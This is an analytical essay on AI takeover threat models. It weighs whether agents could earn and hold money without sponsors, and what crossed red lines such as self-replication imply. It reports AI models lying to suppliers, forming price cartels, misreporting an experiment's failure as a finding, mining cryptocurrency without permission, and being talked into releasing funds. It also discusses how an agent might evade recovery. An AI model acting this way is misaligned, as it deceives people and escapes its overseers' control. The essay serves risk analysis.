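OpenAI's GDPval looks much more favourable to AI, but some of its high scores may not carry over to new tasks. The data company Mercor has tested leading models on the published tasks and on an extended set of its own. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the published tasks and 61.8% on the extended set. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five leading models Mercor lists on the published tasks, at 78.6%, but the highest on the extended set, at 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why the models' ranking changed. Developers may have tuned some models to the published tasks.

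Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue more generally that the tasks in both tests are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

Epoch AI's trial at least partly avoids this problem because it uses the organisation's own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier test, in which a researcher tried to hand over his own tasks and AI failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger trial that followed in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each had about as much background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account, but only one attempt and no human help.

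In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped one job from the trial because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step.

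In November, OpenAI advertised in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its next model produces work that matches industry standards. Hong then tested it at Epoch along with Fable 5.2 and four other models, and none of the six met the standard for employees. An employer can still get a lot of value from a draft that is two-thirds right, because staff can fix the rest. An AI system with no human sponsor would have nobody to do that, and its clients could refuse to pay.

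But to support itself, an AI system would need only one trade that brought in more than it cost, so an average over the whole economy can make it look less able to support itself than it is. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of GDPval, arguing that it chooses fields by their share of the economy when AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. The paper's own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity.

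### Running a business

In Vending-Bench 2, a test from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, a model buys stock, sets prices and negotiates by itself over a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it also has to cope with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Models sometimes broke down in strange ways in the original version of the test. In one case, Claude tried to report a $2 daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime.

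Newer models are better at staying on task, but they have earned far less than they could have. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. In August 2026, three models ran competing machines on a simulated San Francisco street, and Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, as Vending Times reports in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of Andon Labs' estimate, though the estimate assumed no competition for customers.

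Some models tried to gain power over other businesses. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and that it lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These are attempts to gain what Bales calls power over others by economic means. They are better evidence of Fable 5's propensity to seek such power than of its ability to gain it, since Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks news about companies, says the model underperformed on Vending-Bench. Cartels also work only if their members keep to the agreed price, and in the August contest GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

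AI agents have improved faster at running real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that by December, better models and tools had ended most of the loss-making weeks, and the project had reached three cities. Because the tools changed as well as the models, some of the original failure was probably due to poor elicitation. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) covers the series through its third project, in which Claude traded in a marketplace.

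The office shop was in some ways harder to run than an ordinary one, because its customers included people who study how to trick AI models for a living. It was also much easier, because Anthropic provided the premises and customers who had money and wanted the experiment to be interesting. Similar goodwill may have helped Mona, an AI manager that Andon Labs put in charge of a physical shop. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona's shop took in 44,000 Swedish kronor in revenue, not profit, and that Mona lost money on an event in return for publicity.

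Goodwill mattered even more in the AI Village, a project that gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat, and lets the public watch. In spring 2025, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first month. Visitors could advise them, and donors knew they were supporting a charity through an unusual experiment. The organisers have since changed the agents' goals many times, so the Village has no running total that would show how much newer models have improved.

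The most recent attempt ended before it could succeed or fail. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) told the model to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments for the first issues, then asked for permission to start sending official records requests. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if MBA students had written it. He ended the experiment at that point, partly because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product. The model estimated the business's chance of success at 20–40%.

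### Holding money without a bank

An AI system can't legally own anything, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It also can't easily open a bank account in its own name, because banks must verify their customers' identities. The models tested in RepliBench failed even a simple version of this check. Cryptocurrency avoids both problems, because any person or program that has a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it.

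The most famous case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. A stranger then created a joke cryptocurrency based on the chatbot's posts, and the chatbot promoted it. Gifts of the coin brought the chatbot's holdings to more than $1 million on paper, and newspapers called it the first AI millionaire. But Ayrey controlled the wallet and chose which posts to publish.

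In October 2025, the company Nof1 ran a trading contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. The money and the accounts belonged to Nof1. After a little over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. Only two of the six models made a profit, and two weeks is far too short to distinguish skill from luck in such a volatile market.

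The most informative case about keeping assets is Freysa, a game from November 2024. Its designers gave an AI agent control of a prize fund and told it never to release the money. Players paid to send it messages, and the fees added to the fund. The agent refused 481 times. The next message convinced it that its function for sending money out was for receiving it, and it transferred about $47,000. Current models are harder to fool, but an AI system that holds its own money can still lose it if one such attempt succeeds.

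A cryptocurrency wallet also gives an agent only limited protection from the authorities. The companies that issue the main dollar-backed coins can freeze them, and exchanges usually check identities before converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Whoever controls the computer that stores the wallet's key can take everything in the wallet, and if the agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer controls that computer.

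### Revenue is not wealth

In all of these cases, people owned the accounts and could have ended the experiment. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all of their revenue from work that AI does, but the models own none of that money. Revenue earned through AI is therefore not evidence of takeover capability.

An agent without a sponsor would also face stiff competition. Once a model can do a job profitably, thousands of people can rent the same model to do it, and the price of the work will fall towards the cost of computing. An agent in hiding would have to pay that cost plus the cost of staying hidden. A rise in the Remote Labor Index might therefore bring it very little extra income, because everyone else's agents would have improved too.

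One of the concerned camp's answers is that an AI system could steal, since honest competitors don't drive down the returns from theft. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 didn't need legal title to take billions of dollars. They presumably needed people and organisations willing to help them move the money, and an AI system would have to find such help too.

A willing human partner could solve the legal problem by opening accounts and signing contracts. Some American legal scholars even argue that a person could set up a company, write its rules so that software makes every decision, and then resign. But a partner who stays legally owns the money and could keep it, since an AI system can't sue. If the partner receives $4,000 a month and the account holds $100,000, taking the balance would bring in about two years' pay. If the account holds only $8,000, taking it would bring in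 two months' pay, and the partner would earn more in the long run by staying honest. An AI system could keep balances low by using many partners, but each of them could report it.

Control of money doesn't require ownership. A pension fund manager moves billions that belong to other people. If companies let agents place orders, pay invoices and hire contractors, those agents will legally control large sums they don't own.

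Some indirect evidence suggests that delegation is spreading. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) analysed about two quadrillion tokens of AI use on one platform, OpenRouter, and found that more than half came from agents. It measured US companies' exposure to agents by how closely their share prices followed agent use, then compared exposure with job postings. A company one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no significant change in senior ones. This would be consistent with companies delegating tasks to agents while keeping approval with experienced staff, but job postings don't show who authorises payments.

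Delegated control also lasts only as long as the owners allow it. A fund manager who starts buying weapons loses access to the fund, and the bank, the courts and the police will take the owners' side. An agent could do damage before anyone noticed, or make payments that nobody could reverse. But this would be no more than a single theft unless the agent could keep control after the owners objected.

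### What would count

A result would therefore count only if the agent earned a positive net income over many months, had no human sponsor, and faced determined attempts to stop it. Net income is what remains after the agent pays for computing, services and hired labour, costs that headlines about AI shopkeepers usually leave out. Having no sponsor means that nobody keeps supplying accounts, computers or customers out of interest in the experiment. Partners the agent recruited itself would be acceptable, since finding them is part of the ability. The people trying to stop the agent should know it exists and be able to freeze accounts.

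Such an agent might still be poor compared with AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. An agent that cleared $1 million a year would have one forty-thousandth of that. It couldn't quite rent the chips to run one copy of one of the largest models, but it could run dozens of copies of a small one and perhaps survive until a better opportunity came along. It would need far more money to compete with the companies and governments looking for it.

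No documented case meets all three conditions. The experimental agent linked to Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency without permission had no sponsor for this, but it was using other people's computers, and there is no sign that it built up funds it could keep. Both camps expect agents to earn increasing revenue for their owners, so revenue growth won't show which camp is right. They should disagree much more about whether an agent could keep its money for six months after its owner, its bank and the police had all tried to take it.

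Testers could use a dedicated fund to study safely whether an AI agent can keep money that its owner tries to recover. The agent would run a real business with the fund for some months. The owner would then announce that the experiment was over and ask a bank's fraud team to recover the money, and the testers would measure how much the agent still controlled a day, a week and a month later. The testers would have to tell the agent to hold on to the money, as Freysa's designers told Freysa to do, and get consent from everyone whose accounts might be involved.

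## Red lines crossed without catastrophe

Since 2019, AI developers and researchers have warned several times that a particular ability would be dangerous. Models have since gained some of those abilities, and no catastrophe has followed. The warnings were about different harms, most of which had little to do with takeover, although sceptics can read the record as a series of false alarms. Some of the warnings set red lines, which people declared should never be reached or allowed, while others set capability thresholds, which call only for stronger safeguards. A developer who crosses a threshold with those safeguards ready is therefore following the plan.

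### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, and withheld the full version. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, but it set no test for whether the fear was justified. It released larger versions in stages while outside researchers studied misuse and ways to detect the model's text. In August, two graduate students released their own reconstruction of the full model. In November, OpenAI published the original and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

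OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 became a popular example of exaggeration, but people did use later models for the abuses it described, including the influence campaigns OpenAI exposed in 2026. OpenAI misjudged which model would be good enough for these abuses more than it misjudged what people would do with one. The warning wasn't about AI seizing power, so the lack of serious harm after GPT-2's release is hardly evidence about takeover.

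### The Beijing line

In March 2024, 24 experts, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* at a meeting in Beijing. The statement proposed red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, as they had during the Cold War to avoid nuclear war. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the five lines cover autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The replication line, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

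Nine months later, the Fudan group announced a crossing in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). Whether the two models it tested had crossed the Beijing line depends on how strictly the line is read. On a strict reading, the trials didn't show a crossing, because the researchers gave explicit approval by telling the models to replicate, and assistance by providing the weights and a prepared machine. But the line is about what a system is *able* to do, and a model that can copy itself when asked could presumably do so unasked. Pan and colleagues used their own definition, a separate working copy made with no human interference during the trial.

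No later safeguard could have contained these two models, because their weights were already public and could not be recalled. Two years later, there is no known population of rogue copies. This is the most informative case in the record because safeguards can't explain their absence. It is evidence against the view that such copying is almost enough to cause a loss of control, but much weaker evidence against METR's threat model, which also requires agents to earn money, hide and survive pursuit.

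### How replication left Anthropic's policy

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that Anthropic first treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint", then dropped it. The article argues that the rules loosened almost exactly as the models became more capable. Anthropic's policy texts confirm the sequence but only partly support the explanation. In the table, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's term for a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights.

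| Version of the policy | Role of replication | What reaching it would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Threshold: 50% success on a set of replication-related tasks | ASL-3 security before further training, ASL-3 misuse protections before release |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | One of the concerns behind a checkpoint: many software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | More testing, with ASL-3 security in place or close to it |
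| 3.4 (July 2026) | None, except in the history of past changes | Nothing |

The threshold presumably disappeared in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, since the entries for later versions don't mention removing it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives Anthropic's reason for the first change. Anthropic had chosen the replication threshold partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and it later concluded that the abilities, at the level it first considered, didn't require ASL-3 protections. A critic in the online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the downgrade unsettling and complained that Anthropic had not explained it. The policy does give a reason, but offers no evidence for it.

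Another critical post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, disputes whether Anthropic had clearly changed its policy, or had tested the old threshold badly. The test had five tasks, and a model passed a task if it succeeded in one of ten attempts. The post also points out that the 2023 policy covered "containment", which includes stopping a model from stealing its own weights, whereas the 2024 policy covered only "security".

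The date of the downgrade doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic downgraded replication because its models could do it. The downgrade came seven months before Claude Opus 4, and even that model left a working copy in only 6% of Palisade's runs. Live in the Future's timeline lists the downgrade after Claude Opus 4, which makes the dates seem to fit better than they do. The removal of replication fits the idea better because it came in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81% of runs, though Palisade didn't publish that figure until May.

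Anthropic (2023) wrote that a model at the ASL-3 level would not itself pose a risk of escape, because it would be unlikely to survive in the real world or get past even simple security. It reserved real-world replication for a provisional description of the next level, ASL-4. Anyone who cites the 2023 ASL-3 threshold as a failed prediction of disaster is therefore misreading it. However, Anthropic has also dropped ASL-4's replication criterion, which did describe something dangerous.

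OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its framework and moved autonomous replication to a list of "research categories". These don't trigger safeguards the way its tracked categories do.

### ASL-3 and persuasion

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it couldn't rule it out, so its policy required it to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. The protections include programs that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and tighter security for the model's weights.

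Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but the timing raises the suspicion that the company changed the standard to one it could meet.

There is no publicly known mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. This is weak evidence about whether the protections work, because few people attempt such attacks and the laboratory trial that CSIS describes found no significant benefit from the models available at the time.

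Persuasion is different because OpenAI removed the line before it had officially rated any model at the level that required action. Its 2023 framework scored models on persuasion from low to critical. At the critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI rated its leading models of 2024 as medium. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and relied instead on its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and on investigations of influence operations.

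Anthropic had never included persuasion in its commitments, on the grounds that the risk was too poorly understood. That may be a good reason not to set a threshold, but dropping an existing one also ends the record of progress against it. When AI systems beat elite debaters in 2026, there was no longer an official scale for rating the result.

### Mythos and automated research

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability dangerous enough to limit access to the members of Project Glasswing, although it had set no threshold for that ability. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations only as something to investigate, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no hacking threshold either.

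On 9 June, two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. No cyber catastrophe has followed, but the period did include real break-ins during tests and the emergency over PHP. The restriction looks fairly well supported as a warning that such models could do serious damage.

The latest crossing concerns AI research, which is much closer to takeover than the earlier ones because one of METR's two precursors was a tenfold speed-up of researchers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A document from the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty,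 that Anthropic's newest model did not meet the threshold by itself.

METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The 0.03 gap between METR's figure and the threshold is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement, so the exact date of the crossing matters little.

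On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause went further than its policy strictly required. But pausing public releases does not by itself slow the use of AI inside the company, where automated research happens. It is also far too early to conclude that this crossing was uneventful.

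### Four explanations for the quiet

Red lines may have been crossed without catastrophe because the warnings were false, the lines were deliberately set early, or the safeguards worked. Developers may also have moved the lines because they had reached them. Each of these explanations predicts different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The warning was false | Models with the ability do little harm even where nobody adds safeguards |
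| The line was early on purpose | The developer said so before the crossing, and knew roughly how far off the danger was |
| The safeguards worked | Serious attempts failed because of them, or similar models without them did more harm |
| The developer moved the line because it was reached | The revision came close to the crossing, with no new evidence about the danger |

The first explanation fits the strongest claims about the Fudan result, since the models had no special safeguards.

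The second fits Anthropic's 2023 threshold. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. But in its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. Some tests also left out basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic's intention to set the line early is therefore well documented, but nobody knows how early it was, which limits its use as a measure of the distance to takeover.

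Evidence that the safeguards work is limited. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated system at least as good as its outside bug hunters at finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The system should help make the filters stronger, but it doesn't show that they have ever stopped someone who could have carried out an attack.

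Open-weight models could provide a better test, because anyone can remove their safeguards. If they still lag by 6 to 10 months in hacking, as they did in 2025, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. A sharp rise in serious attacks soon afterwards would suggest that restricting Mythos had prevented some. If attacks did not rise, the original warning would look too strong, unless defenders had used the extra months to repair their software.

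The wider history of Anthropic's commitments gives some support to the fourth explanation. In 2023 the company promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. That could be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company had much less to lose by stopping.

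By contrast, Anthropic's handling of the research threshold is evidence that the company was not just trying to avoid crossing its own lines. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold so that it would not count as met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI was making that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. This made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was approaching it. Yet four months later Anthropic declared it met, based on a forecast it could easily have kept private.

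### What quiet years can show

If crossing a line brings a chance p of disaster each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is:

P(n quiet years) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares warnings of different strengths with the view that the crossing was harmless. The hypothetical reader starts out 50% confident in each warning.

| Yearly chance of disaster, according to the warning | Chance of three quiet years | Confidence in the warning afterwards | Quiet years needed to cut its odds tenfold |
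|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 49% | 229 |
| 10% | 73% | 42% | 22 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

Three years without a catastrophe therefore refute only warnings of high yearly risk. Someone who thought that crossing a red line made disaster 90% likely each year should give up that view, but someone who said 10% has little reason to change their mind. At the usual 5% significance level, three such years rule out only yearly risks above about 63%.

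None of the warnings described here included a yearly figure, let alone one that high. Pan and colleagues came closest in tone, describing a worst case in which AI systems form a species and collude against humans. The years without catastrophe have mostly refuted a claim that few of the people issuing warnings had made. But the warnings deserve no credit for this, because without numbers, the people who issued them can always say afterwards that they meant the weaker version.

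The calculation also leaves out anything people do to reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers and governments behave. Suppose that a model without safeguards would have a 90% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that safeguards prevent 95% of disasters. The yearly risk falls to 4.5%, and the chance of three years without a disaster rises to 87%. Those three years would provide almost no evidence about how dangerous the model would have been without safeguards, which is what someone deciding whether to relax them needs to know.

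Risk can also grow as models improve. If the risk of catastrophe was 1% in the first year, 5% in the second and 20% in the third, the chance of three years without one would be 75%, about the same as with a constant annual risk of 9%. Someone who knew only that no catastrophe had happened couldn't tell these two cases apart, although the fourth year would be far more dangerous if the risk were growing.

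The crossings also can't be added up as repeated trials of one claim, because they tested different claims. The year without catastrophe after GPT-2 tested a claim about fake news, and the one after Claude Opus 4 tested a claim about weapons. Only the replication and research lines bear directly on takeover, and the research line was declared crossed less than a month ago.

Smaller incidents are more informative than the absence of catastrophe. If replication were close to causing a loss of control, there should be a growing number of partial escapes that took days or weeks to contain. Even a moderate warning implies that such escapes should be much more common than disasters, so a few years without any would be evidence against it. No replicating model has escaped in this way, but break-ins by AI agents went from a surprise to a recurring problem within 2026. The absence of catastrophe is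 therefore more reassuring about replication than about hacking.

### Do false alarms cost credibility?

Even a reasonable warning may do harm if nothing happens and people then ignore later warnings. Weather researchers have studied this for decades, and their results conflict.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people than otherwise expected in parts of the United States where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Yet *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and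 Cutter, 1998) found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people on the Carolina coast evacuated for a hurricane.

False alarms can reduce credibility, but one or two do not destroy it. The deaths are probably more important evidence than people's own accounts of what they did in a storm, which may be inaccurate. However, places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways.

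AI warnings seem more likely to lose people's trust than weather warnings. People in a tornado's path have seen pictures of what tornadoes do, but nobody has seen an AI takeover. Tornado warnings also come from a public agency with nothing to sell, while many AI warnings come from companies whose products look more impressive if they are dangerous. That is why some people took the restriction of Mythos for marketing. A tornado warning also expires within hours, so people soon know whether it was false. Most AI warnings have no end date, which protects the people who issue them from being clearly wrong but gives listeners no way to learn whom to trust.

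Precautions can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. If taking shelter prevents harm a thousand times greater than the inconvenience, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a tornado is above 0.1%, even though nearly all warnings issued at that level will be false. The same reasoning can justify precautions against an unlikely AI takeover. But delaying a useful AI model does far more harm than spending an hour in a basement, so a developer can't justify every precaution by how bad a takeover would be.

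In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

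### Saying in advance what a crossing would mean

Anyone who declares a red line could also publish the probability of harm if it is crossed, specifying the harm, the period, and the safeguards assumed. They should include the probability if the line is not crossed, because the difference between the two is how much a crossing should change the estimated risk.

For example, suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of an escape that takes a government over a month to contain at 1%. It might write that this will rise to 5% if an agent keeps copies of itself running for a week against a professional security team and the company adds no new safeguards. If the agent did so and two years then passed without such an escape or new safeguards, the odds favouring 5% over 1% would fall by only about 8%. Sceptics couldn't say the forecast had been refuted, and the written figures would keep the developer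 from later claiming to have predicted something much worse or much milder.

Warnings of modest risk can also be tested if there are enough of them. The outcome of a single 10% warning is weak evidence either way. But if a forecaster issued thirty such warnings about independent events and the 10% estimates were accurate, the chance that none would come true is about 4%. After a record like that, people would have good reason to trust the next warning less. Catastrophe warnings about different developers' models can't provide thirty independent cases if the models share the same weaknesses, but smaller harms, such as break-ins that last more than a week, could provide a usable record within a few years.

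Developers have good reasons to avoid such precision. A published line gives them an incentive to train a model that stops just short of it, or to argue about definitions if the model crosses it. Anthropic also maintains that AI is changing too fast to specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and its repeated revisions of the research threshold support this. But a developer can leave the choice of test open and still say how dangerous it thinks the ability would be. The 2023 policy partly did this by stating that a model at its replication threshold would probably not survive on its own. It gave no probability, but because of that sentence, readers can tell three years later that crossing the line was never expected to mean disaster.
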